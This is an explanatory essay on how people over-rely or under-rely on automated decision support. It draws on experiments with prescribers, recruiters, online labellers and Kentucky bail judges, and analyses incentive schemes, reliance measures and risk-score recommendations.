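# Designing automated decision support around complacency, bias and moral hazard

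## How care and judgement slip when a machine helps people decide

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, warning or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Pharmacists use programs that flag dangerous doses, judges use scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, and radiologists use software that marks suspicious patches on a scan. The hope is that the person and the software will make different mistakes, so each can make up for the other's. In practice, people often check less than they would alone, or favour advice that suits them, and leave the software's errors uncorrected.

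Employers, designers and lawmakers have tried many remedies, from pay schemes to legal duties of human oversight. One of the simplest is to write down the criteria for a decision and have people judge each one separately. It is hard to tell whether this reduces errors in practice, partly because errors that look the same can have different causes.

### Four failings and their causes

Complacency is reduced checking of a system that usually works. For example, someone who looks through the junk folder every week might stop after a year in which the spam filter made no mistakes, and then miss a job offer. People have limited attention, so they check a reliable machine less and use the attention elsewhere. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.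 Complacency also gets worse as the system becomes more reliable. In one experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, though they still caught fewer than people doing the job by hand. Checking a good system less often is reasonable up to a point, and the same paper counts it as a failing only when checking falls below the rate the task calls for and performance suffers.

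Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It causes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. A driver makes an error of commission when he follows the satnav into a road despite a sign marking it as closed. A writer makes an error of omission when she sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing. In both cases, the person believes the software is a better judge than it is.

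Both errors occur in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed for nine simulated cases with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. In the simple cases, correct alerts cut omission errors by 38.3% compared with no alerts, and incorrect alerts raised them by 33.3%. False alarms led to commission errors at a rate of 65.8% in the simple cases and 51.7% in the complex ones, so overload cannot fully explain the errors. Practising clinicians also accept wrong advice from machines. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted the software's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. One patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result.

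With selective adherence, a person follows advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believed or preferred. A man who wants to have a picnic, for example, quotes the weather app when it forecasts sun but says it is always wrong when it forecasts rain. His average opinion of the app may be sensible, but whether he trusts a given forecast depends on what he wants. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe the underlying habit as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and remember whatever supports an existing view. It can lead people to rely too much on software that reinforces their errors and too little on software that might correct them.

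Moral hazard, a term from economics, means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss from an error and cannot fully observe the care taken. The standard everyday example is a driver who squeezes a fully insured hire car into parking spaces he would avoid in his own. A loan officer who accepts whatever the software recommends may be in the same position, because the bank bears the loss and her manager sees only that her file agrees with the system. This can happen even if she is attentive and knows the software is poor, because she has too little incentive to take care.

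Researchers disagree on how to separate these terms. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish them by the type of machine error. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. By that definition, the spell-checker example is complacency. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies, use the two terms interchangeably and trace the behaviour partly to limited attention and partly to a general wish to save mental effort. Alberdi (2009) argued that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation when the real one is more complicated, because how a person uses computer help depends on the case, the person's skill and the tool's design. The four causes are therefore better treated as questions to ask about an error than as categories that every error fits, and most real cases probably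 mix two or three of them.

### Why the cause matters to a designer

A pharmacist might approve a wrong dose that the software had passed as safe. The log would show only that she clicked to approve it. She may have been serving three customers at once, or thought the software never missed an overdose. She may have already decided the dose was fine and welcomed the software's agreement. Or her employer may count prescriptions per hour while somebody else answers for mistakes.

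Suppose the designer now adds a warning that the software misses one dangerous dose in five. This could make the inattentive pharmacist more alert and correct the one who trusted the software too much. It may do nothing for the pharmacist who gains by not checking, because she still gains just as much. It might even backfire with the pharmacist who follows advice only when it suits her, since it gives her a standing excuse to ignore advice she dislikes.

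Some evidence suggests that higher stakes and accountability to others reduce over-reliance on machines. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, reports that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits. They rely less on wrong advice when a right answer matters more to them, as when avoiding an unprofessional email to a boss, than when it matters little, as when judging the mood of a tweet. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier work in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and other work in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. Instruction alone may help less, since *The VIBE-HI framework*, an article on AI-written code in healthcare, reports that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices and resist simple training.

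Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the broadest recent assessment in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence on general-purpose AI to which over 100 experts contributed. They conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The experiment is useful because it links both effort and attitudes to uncorrected errors in the same task. Extra effort gives people a reason to let errors pass, but this is moral hazard only if someone else bears the loss.

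Bengio and colleagues also list remedies that researchers have proposed, including helping users form accurate expectations of a system, making them think slowly and deliberately, raising their accountability, and testing employees from time to time with "reliance drills". For all of these, they caution that people often hand work to AI because it is convenient, so a measure that makes them do the work themselves runs against their incentives.

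### Rubrics, checklists and predictive scores

A structured decision rubric is a written set of criteria that are each judged separately in a fixed way, with the overall decision based on those judgements. Someone buying a used car could score the engine, bodywork and service history from one to five, using written descriptions of each score, and buy only if every score is at least three.

A checklist for the same purchase would list steps to confirm before going on, such as testing the brakes and comparing the chassis number with the papers. The ticks show that the buyer took these steps, but they do not rate the car. A predictive score might come from a website that compares the car with the records of thousands of others and puts the chance of a major repair within a year at 30%. Here a formula weighs the evidence, and the buyer has to decide how far to believe the result.

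People confuse rubrics with predictive scores because both usually end in a number. In a rubric, a person looks at the case and judges each criterion, and a rule fixed in advance combines the marks. A predictive score is a statistical model's estimate of an outcome, based on past data, so it is a form of machine advice and open to all four failings.

A rubric might help by directing attention to each criterion in turn and making it harder for one attractive feature to colour the whole judgement. It also leaves a record that a supervisor can inspect, which matters if people lack an incentive to take care. But a buyer who has fallen in love with a car can still inflate the score for its service history, and a bored one can give every criterion the same score without opening the bonnet. A rubric structures the judgement of people who are willing to judge, but we need evidence to know whether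 it does anything for those who aren't.

### Measuring reliance

To find out whether any remedy works, a designer has to measure reliance. It is more informative to measure it separately for cases in which the advice was right and cases in which it was wrong. Over-reliance is then the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. The more obvious measures, trust surveys and overall agreement rates, are misleading because surveys measure a feeling and agreement rates combine agreement with good and bad advice.

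An invented example shows the difference. Software gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Advice wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The user is right in the 76 cases where they accepted good advice and in the 6 where they rejected bad advice, so joint accuracy is 82%. Under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%, and over-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

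This user's accuracy of 82% beats the software's own 80%, but the user caught fewer than a third of the software's mistakes, and catching mistakes was presumably why the employer kept a person in the loop. A second user could also reach 82% by accepting only 66 of the 80 right recommendations and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones, which gives an over-reliance of 20% and an under-reliance of 17.5%. If a missed error kills someone and a needless objection takes five minutes, the second user is far better, even though both have the same accuracy. Under-reliance needs as much attention as over-reliance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* discusses automation bias alongside algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate than they are. A remedy that merely makes people suspicious will cut over-reliance and raise under-reliance, perhaps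 with no gain overall.

The two shares don't show whether the advice changed anybody's mind. Suppose the user had written down a first answer before seeing the advice. In the 20 cases of wrong advice, this answer was right 11 times, and the user kept it in 6 cases and gave it up in 5. In the other 9, the user would have been wrong without any software. Over-reliance is still 70%, but the advice did damage only in the 5 cases where the user gave up a right answer. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer family of measures that captures this. One takes the cases where a person starts out right and the advice is wrong, and gives the share in which the person keeps that answer (here 6 out of 11, or 55%). A matching measure covers people who start out wrong and switch to right advice. Of the 22 experiments in their review, 10 use the older approach and 10 the newer one. Some formulas also divide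 by the number of initial disagreements between person and software, which gives another figure for the same behaviour, so a percentage for over-reliance is hard to interpret without its denominator.

### What an experiment can show about bias

Over-reliance of 70% does not prove that the user judged badly. If the user had only the advice to go on and could not tell the 20 bad recommendations from the 80 good ones, the best policy would be to accept them all. That would give 80% accuracy, no under-reliance, and 100% over-reliance.

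Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers should call a decision biased only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. That person would need to know the available choices, the possible outcomes and the score for each combination of choice and outcome. They would also need some basis for working out how likely each outcome is after seeing the advice. The best decision is the choice with the highest expected score, which may differ from the one that turns out to score highest.

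Their example uses software that predicts flight delays. Participants choose whether to book a flight. Booking earns 0.5 points if the flight is on time and loses 1 if it is late; declining loses 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. If q is the probability of a delay, booking earns an average of 0.5(1 − q) − q = 0.5 − 1.5q points, and declining earns an average of −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q = −0.5 + 1.3q. The two are equal when q is 1/2.8, about 36%, so a rational participant books below that probability and declines above it.

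Suppose, using invented figures, that the software is right 80% of the time, for late and punctual flights alike, and that it predicts a delay. If one flight in ten is late, the probability of a delay given this warning is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, and the participant should book anyway. If three flights in ten are late, the probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, and the participant should decline. A participant who knows the software's accuracy but not how common delays are cannot tell which case applies. If they follow the warning and the flight leaves on time, they have shown no bias, because they had to guess how common delays were when the experimenter hadn't told them.

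Hullman and colleagues then examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their test applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants what they needed to identify the best decision, and 3 of those 10 did so only in some conditions. Another 4 were described in too little detail to tell. Of the 39, 14 paid a flat reward that did not depend on how good the answers were. Participants on flat pay have little to gain by checking, so some of what those papers attributed to psychology may be due to incentives.

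Even so, comparisons between randomised groups deserve more confidence than the diagnosis that usually comes with them. If researchers randomly assign people to two interfaces and one group makes fewer errors, the interface caused the difference, whatever the participants knew about base rates. Hullman and colleagues accept this. But the result doesn't show that the worse group reasoned badly, still less that it suffered from automation bias.

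Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment that relies on participants' own knowledge, such as their sense of how often flights are late, also grades them on whether their prior beliefs happen to match the researcher's data. That seems right for strangers doing an unfamiliar task online. It applies less to a radiologist at her own workstation, who knows roughly how rare cancer is among her patients and the consequences of missing a case. But such participants are unusual in this literature. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on laypeople or crowd workers.

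## Recruiters and paid testers: why people check less and whether pay can change it

Some experiments on reliance do use professionals. For the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from a freelance platform and gave each 44 applications for a software-engineering job. They saw one application at a time, clicked to open parts of the CV, and decided whether to call the applicant for an interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew which applicants had the required ability.

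He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One worked unaided. The other three received recommendations from software that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told each group which version it had. They practised on twelve applications, eight of them with the software, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32, which they judged without feedback. Recruiters charged their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and, unlike participants on flat pay, could earn up to $20 more for accuracy.

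| Software | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The clearest result was that recruiters with the 75% software spent ten seconds longer on each application than those who worked unaided, while those with the 85% software spent slightly less. The groups clicked about the same number of times, so the recruiters with the 75% software probably spent the extra time weighing the same information.

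The result for accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the worse software made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the better software, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about half the time if the two programs had the same effect. Dell'Acqua's claim that worse software led to better judgements rests mainly on another measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. It ran from 1 (wrong and extremely confident) to 10 (right and extremely confident). Unaided recruiters averaged 7.08. The 75% software raised the average by 0.29 and the 85% software by 0.08, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Some of that difference may reflect recruiters' confidence rather than their choice of whom to interview.

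Retellings of the results omit this distinction. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an HBS AI Institute article for managers, calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time recruiters spent but not for the decisions they made.

### Why better software can reduce effort

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a model in which recruiters judge the software correctly. A recruiter sees the software's estimate of the chance that an applicant is good enough. She can act on it, or she can put in effort C to investigate and find out for certain. She values a right decision at 1 and a wrong one at 0.

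Suppose C is 0.2. If the software estimates the chance at 70%, acting on that estimate gives her a 70% chance of being right, and investigating raises this to 100%. The gain of 0.3 is more than C, so she investigates. If the software estimates the chance at 90%, the gain is only 0.1, so she doesn't. In general, she investigates only when the estimate lies between C and 1 − C.

Suppose one program puts every applicant at either 70% or 30%, so the recruiter investigates all of them and gets every decision right. A more precise program puts every applicant at 90% or 10%, so she investigates none and gets one in ten wrong, which means the better software has led to worse decisions. A perfect program would bring accuracy back to 100%, which is why Dell'Acqua describes the relationship between the software's precision and the accuracy of the final decisions as U-shaped.

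The recruiter prefers the sharper program. It gives her 0.9 with no effort, compared with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when she investigates everything. Her employer may prefer the vaguer one, because the employer suffers most of the loss from a bad hire and doesn't bear the recruiter's effort, a conflict of interest known as moral hazard.

The model's weak point is its assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort will find the right answer. Dell'Acqua assumes this to keep the mathematics simple, and says the same tension would remain if effort only improved a recruiter's accuracy. That is right as long as a person who tries can improve on the machine's advice. But in his experiment, unaided recruiters were right only 72% of the time. A recruiter who started making an effort, but ignored the 85% accurate software and relied on her own reading of the CV, would probably have done worse.

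### Would the software have done better alone?

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, Collins (2024) compares the recruiters' accuracy with that of the software they used. Recruiters with the 75% accurate program were right 75.4% of the time, almost no better than the program alone. Those with the 85% accurate program were right 74.4% of the time, more than ten percentage points worse than the program alone. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

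The figures for how often recruiters followed the advice support him. Under-reliance did at least as much damage here as inattention. Recruiters whose software was 85% accurate departed from its advice in about 26% of cases, although it was wrong in only about 15%. Even if they had caught every error, at least 11 of every 26 departures would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The group with near-perfect software had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they departed from its advice in 15% of cases, and nearly all of those departures must have been mistakes.

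Collins also doubts that the experiment isolates the effect of accuracy, because the descriptions of the two programs differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters read that the better program had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words might have changed how they behaved. He suspects that the difference in accuracy between the two groups would not replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. He also quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none. In the working paper, however, recruiters with high-quality AI did better on average, at 74.4% against 72.3%.

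How far Collins's conclusion extends depends on whether the person knows something the software doesn't. The recruiters in this experiment had little chance to, because software engineers had built the programs from the same survey that supplied the CVs, and the recruiters couldn't phone an applicant or ask for a work sample, as recruiters sometimes can in practice. Dell'Acqua points out that applicants use websites to tailor their CVs to screening software, and a person might notice a CV written that way. The experiment doesn't show whether recruiters would. An employer should find out whether people improve on the software's decisions before paying them to check it more carefully.

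### When it pays to accept worse advice

Like most performance pay, Dell'Acqua's accuracy bonus paid a recruiter the same for a right answer whether she had worked it out or copied it from the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues argue in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2026) that this kind of reward leads people to over-rely on AI even if they are perfectly rational and know exactly how reliable the advice is.

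Their argument compares two choices, accepting the advice and solving the problem alone. Let γ be the reward for a right final answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. These need not be money, and could include praise, blame or legal liability. Let λ be the cost in time and effort of solving the problem. P_AI is the probability that the advice is right, and P_H is the probability that the person would be right alone. On average, accepting the advice is worth

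P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

and solving the problem is worth

P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ.

The person accepts when accepting is worth at least as much as solving. Multiplying out the brackets leaves −β on both sides, where it cancels, so the condition becomes P_AI(γ + β) ≥ P_H(γ + β) − λ. Dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and the effort of solving a case is equivalent to losing 2. Suppose also that a person working alone is right 85% of the time. Then λ/(γ + β) = 2/20 = 0.10, so she accepts any advice that is at least 75% reliable (0.85 − 0.10). At exactly 75%, accepting is worth 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points and solving is worth 8.5 − 1.5 − 2 = 5 points. If the advice is 80% reliable, she takes it and makes five more mistakes per hundred cases than she would alone.

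Those extra mistakes are not always a problem. If the employer had the same stakes as the worker and also bore the cost of her time, accepting the 80% advice would suit them both. The mistakes become a problem when the employer has more to lose than she does. Suppose the employer gains 100 points from a right answer, loses 100 from a wrong one, and values the worker's effort at the same 2 points. The employer would then want her to accept advice only if it was at least 84% reliable, because her effort is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than 1 percentage point (2/200). If the advice is between 75% and 84% reliable, she accepts it, but the employer would rather she didn't.

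Raising the stakes for the worker narrows the gap but never closes it. If γ and β both double to 20, she accepts advice that is at least 80% reliable. Holstein and colleagues propose a different remedy, a bonus, θ, for a right answer that the person has worked out alone. The rule then becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β).

The distortion disappears when θ·P_H equals λ, so the right bonus is λ/P_H. In the example this is 2/0.85, or about 2.35 points. It has to exceed the effort cost of 2 because she collects it only 85% of the time. Too large a bonus causes the opposite error. With a bonus of 5 points, she would solve the problem herself unless the advice was more than 96% reliable, even though she is right only 85% of the time. To set the bonus correctly, an employer needs to know how much effort each case takes and how often each worker is right. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge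 that both are hard to observe.

### Testing the bonus

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people recruited online. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose either to follow it or to classify the photograph themselves on a second screen that didn't show the AI's answer. The researchers picked ten photographs on which people and the AI were about equally good, ten on which the AI was better and ten on which people were better, so that people could improve on the AI's answers in some cases.

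Each group of 60 worked under a different pay scheme. All three schemes had the same maximum payout of £1.80, so a higher maximum could not explain any difference between the groups.

| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for choosing to solve and being right | None | 3p | 6p, only if the AI's confidence was low |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
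| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Advice followed where the AI beat people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses made people follow the AI less often but barely changed overall accuracy. People followed the AI about half the time under standard pay, 13% of the time under the fixed bonus and 20% under the targeted bonus. The fixed bonus lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and the targeted bonus raised it by one.

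The one-point gain is tiny, about 0.09 standard deviations, and may not be real. Holstein and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.04, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. A t-statistic is the difference between two groups divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and researchers usually look for a value of about 2. But with 60 people in each group, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations would ordinarily give a t-statistic of about 0.5. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise, which may have made the data look more certain than they were.

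The targeted bonus looks better on the photographs where people beat the AI, which is where the theory predicts a gain. Accuracy there rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, an increase an employer would welcome. But by the same arithmetic, the t-statistic would be about 1.4, so the result needs a larger trial. Another comparison makes the role of targeting less certain. The targeted group was more accurate than the group on standard pay by 1.3 points on photographs that carried the bonus and by 1.0 point on photographs without it. If the bonus worked by directing effort to the right cases, the first gain should exceed the second by more than 0.3 points.

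Participants offered the targeted bonus also reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number finished gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 under standard pay. An employer might accept that drop in exchange for a lower error rate, though perhaps not with a backlog of cases.

Participants could also claim the bonus without doing the work, by looking at the AI's answer, choosing to solve the case, and entering the same answer on the next screen. Some commented that they did this for the money when they already agreed with the AI. People who solve a case themselves will often agree with the AI anyway, and the match rate was 17.3% even without a bonus. But it rose to 45.4% under the fixed bonus, and genuine agreement is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

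Copying also makes the reliance figures harder to interpret. On photographs where the AI was better than people, the targeted bonus cut the share of advice followed from 73.4% to 52.3%. Accuracy on those photographs rose despite this apparently serious under-reliance. Many participants who declined to follow the AI were probably still using its answer, so the button they pressed is a poor measure of whether they thought for themselves.

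### When correcting an error takes extra work

An employer can also change how much effort checking takes, sometimes without meaning to. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* cites on automation bias. Participants saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse-gas emissions, each beside a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half of those who marked a figure as incorrect also had to type in the right one.

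The typing requirement added work to every objection, so people objected less often to both right and wrong figures. Over-reliance therefore rose and under-reliance fell. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how often the software errs and how serious each kind of mistake is. In this experiment, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, a far higher error rate than most employers would tolerate in software.

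The result also matters for written criteria, because a form that asks for reasons only when someone overrides the software makes disagreeing more work than agreeing too. Requiring everyone to complete the form would avoid this, although Beck and colleagues didn't test that.

The researchers offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference. The incentive was weak, since someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5p from it and might reasonably have ignored it. So the result is little evidence about larger bonuses or bonuses that more people can win.

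Beck and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants were already trying and the task was too hard for some of them. The types of error they caught support this. They spotted 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counted as valid, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Paying people more can't make them apply a rule they don't understand, and showing them the rule evidently wasn't enough either. A structured decision rubric would also make them check each rule separately, which this experiment did not require.

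Half the participants saw three correct figures from the AI at the start and half saw three wrong ones, but the two groups performed about equally well on the rest. That counts against the idea that people become complacent after a few good results, though ten tables are too few to show what happens after months with a reliable system. Attitudes mattered more than this early experience. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, the sceptics were more accurate overall. The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so making people more sceptical might not make them more accurate. Errors were also common in this task, and scepticism might help less when the software is nearly always right.

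### Paying people to check

So far the choice has been between accepting advice and working alone, but most people who use software at work can also let it do the task and then check the result. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this option mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker decides whether to hand the task to the AI and, if so, how much effort to put into checking. She finds more errors the more effort she puts in, but with diminishing returns. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

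Huang and colleagues show that workers in this model fall into three groups: those who do the task by hand, those who delegate without checking, and those who delegate and check. Small differences in ability can move a worker abruptly from one group to another. A manager who tracks average work quality might therefore see no warning before someone stops checking altogether.

With the numbers in their illustration, a better AI can lead to worse work. A worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, a difference of 14. She succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Suppose that doing the task takes effort she values at 1, and that she is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worthwhile. Delegating saves her that effort but reduces her expected payoff from the outcome by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, so she does the task herself. If her employer pays for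 an upgrade that raises the AI's success rate to 70%, the reduction is only 14 × 0.05 = 0.7. She now delegates, and the success rate of her work falls from 75% to 70%, even though she has made no mistake about the AI.

This is close to Dell'Acqua's result, but Huang and colleagues also compare ways of paying people. In their calculations, giving workers part of the employer's gain from a success stopped some of them from delegating blindly, but for others the change in behaviour was worth less to the employer than the payment. Paying directly for checking worked better. It widened the range of workers who checked and narrowed the range for whom the AI lowered the quality of work.

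All of this is theory. Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data using one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays, but they say this does not test its causal claims. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time and fully matched the expert diagnoses in 15 cases (39.5%), compared with 17 (44.7%) when working alone.

To pay for checking, an employer also has to be able to observe it, and the two bonus schemes above show how hard that is. Dell'Acqua could count seconds and clicks, but recruiters paid by the second could leave the page open. Holstein and colleagues paid people for choosing to solve a case, and many chose to solve it and then copied the answer. Catching an error that the employer has planted is harder to fake, and airports test luggage screeners this way.

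## Judges with risk scores: when a recommendation shifts the blame

Judges get no bonus for deciding bail correctly, but if a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, newspapers may blame her and voters may remove her. If she detains someone who would have behaved, nobody finds out, because he never had the chance to misbehave. A software recommendation can change how much blame she expects, even if it adds nothing to what she knows about the defendant.

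Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how judges in Kentucky made bail decisions between 2011 and 2013. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court official phoned a judge and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The judge could release the defendant without payment or set money bail, a sum the defendant had to post to go free. The official also calculated a pretrial risk score, which indicates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released, by adding up points from yes-or-no questions about the defendant's record, the charge and personal circumstances such as a verified local address. The official told the judge the risk level but not the score. The level was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24.

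This tool is a predictive score because officials derived it from a statistical model of past cases, although Albright calls it a checklist tool. Nobody had to weigh each criterion, which a rubric would have required.

A risk score ranks defendants, but it becomes a recommendation only when somebody chooses the level of risk at which judges should stop releasing people. Kentucky's legislators recommended release without money bail for every score below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had been granting such release in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the legislators would have had to set the cutoff at 4.

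### How cover changes a decision

Suppose a judge bears a loss of C if she detains a defendant, whatever he would have done if released, and a loss of L if she releases someone who then misbehaves. If the chance of misbehaviour is p, her average loss from release is pL. She detains when pL is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. With C = 1 and L = 4, her threshold is 25%.

If the software recommends release and the defendant misbehaves, the judge can point out that she followed the recommendation, so L falls to 3 and her threshold rises to 33%. If the software recommends detention and she releases him anyway, a bad outcome looks worse than it would have without a recommendation, so L rises to 5 and her threshold falls to 20%. Her estimate of each defendant's risk stays the same, but after a lenient recommendation she releases a defendant with a 30% risk whom she would otherwise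 have jailed, and after a harsh one she jails a defendant with a 22% risk whom she would otherwise have released.

Calling the lenient case moral hazard because the judge takes a bigger risk once someone else shares the blame assumes that she bore the right amount of blame to begin with. If the public would put L at 3, a judge who put it at 4 because she feared for her seat was jailing too many people, and sharing the blame corrects that. Albright likewise points out that recommendations may bring a judge's incentives closer to the public interest.

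### The price of defying a recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this idea into a model. A designer decides when the software recommends jail and when it recommends release. The judge sees the recommendation, considers it alongside what she alone knows, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, and decides. She and the designer want to avoid the same errors, but she faces an extra penalty if she defies the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The penalty might be an audit, a public backlash, or the keener loss people feel when they compare a bad outcome with the option they turned down.

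In this model, detention brings the judge a loss only if the defendant would have behaved. If the loss is 1 for a needless detention and 3 for a bad release, she detains when 3p > 1 − p, which again gives a threshold of 25%. An added penalty of 1 for a bad release against advice changes the condition to 4p > 1 − p and lowers the threshold to 20%.

The judge therefore follows recommendations more often than her own information warrants, and so fails to use some of what she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this loss can outweigh the value of the advice, so that she would decide better without a recommendation. The danger is greatest in cases so uncertain that she may well be wrong whatever she decides, because she then cares mainly about agreeing with the software.

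They propose two changes to the software. If judges are afraid to defy a jail recommendation, the software should recommend jail less often. It could also return "don't know" when its prediction is least certain, which leaves the judge free to use her own information.

Their simplest example shows how much each change might help. The judge and the software each have one clue, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Using the costs of 1 and 3 from above, the average cost of errors per defendant is given below for two judges, one who faces no penalty for defying a recommendation and one who never dares to defy a jail recommendation.

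| What the judge sees | No penalty | Never defies "jail" |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| "Jail" for 50%, "release" for 50% | 0.188 | 0.219 |
| "Jail" for 43%, "release" for 57% | 0.191 | 0.214 |
| "Jail" for 27%, "release" for 36%, "don't know" for 36% | 0.127 | 0.136 |

Even the timid judge does far better with recommendations than without them. Her timidity raises the loss from 0.188 to 0.219, and recommending jail less often removes only about a seventh of that increase. Adding a "don't know" message helps much more, but it helps the fearless judge nearly as much, because three messages carry more information than two. These figures assume the software has as much information as the judge, and the case for withholding a recommendation would differ if it had less.

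Withholding a recommendation is also harder to justify where judges normally see the full risk score, because the designer would then have to hide the score in borderline cases. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that hiding it can still be worthwhile if the hidden scores add little information and judges would have read them as instructions.

### What happened in Kentucky

Kentucky is a good place to test whether recommendations themselves affect judges' decisions, because judges could already hear the risk labels before legislators introduced recommendations in June 2011. If the recommendations only conveyed information, they should have changed nothing. If they shielded judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but not with high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation. Judges could easily override a recommendation by giving an official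 a brief reason such as "flight risk".

Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Judges granted low-risk and moderate-risk defendants release without money bail 15 percentage points more often, up from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. But the same law also required officials to mention the risk labels, which they could previously leave out. Some judges may have been reacting to labels they had not heard before.

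To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, and afterwards they were 12.7 points more likely. The 6.2-point increase combines the effect of the recommendation with any effect of newly mentioned labels.

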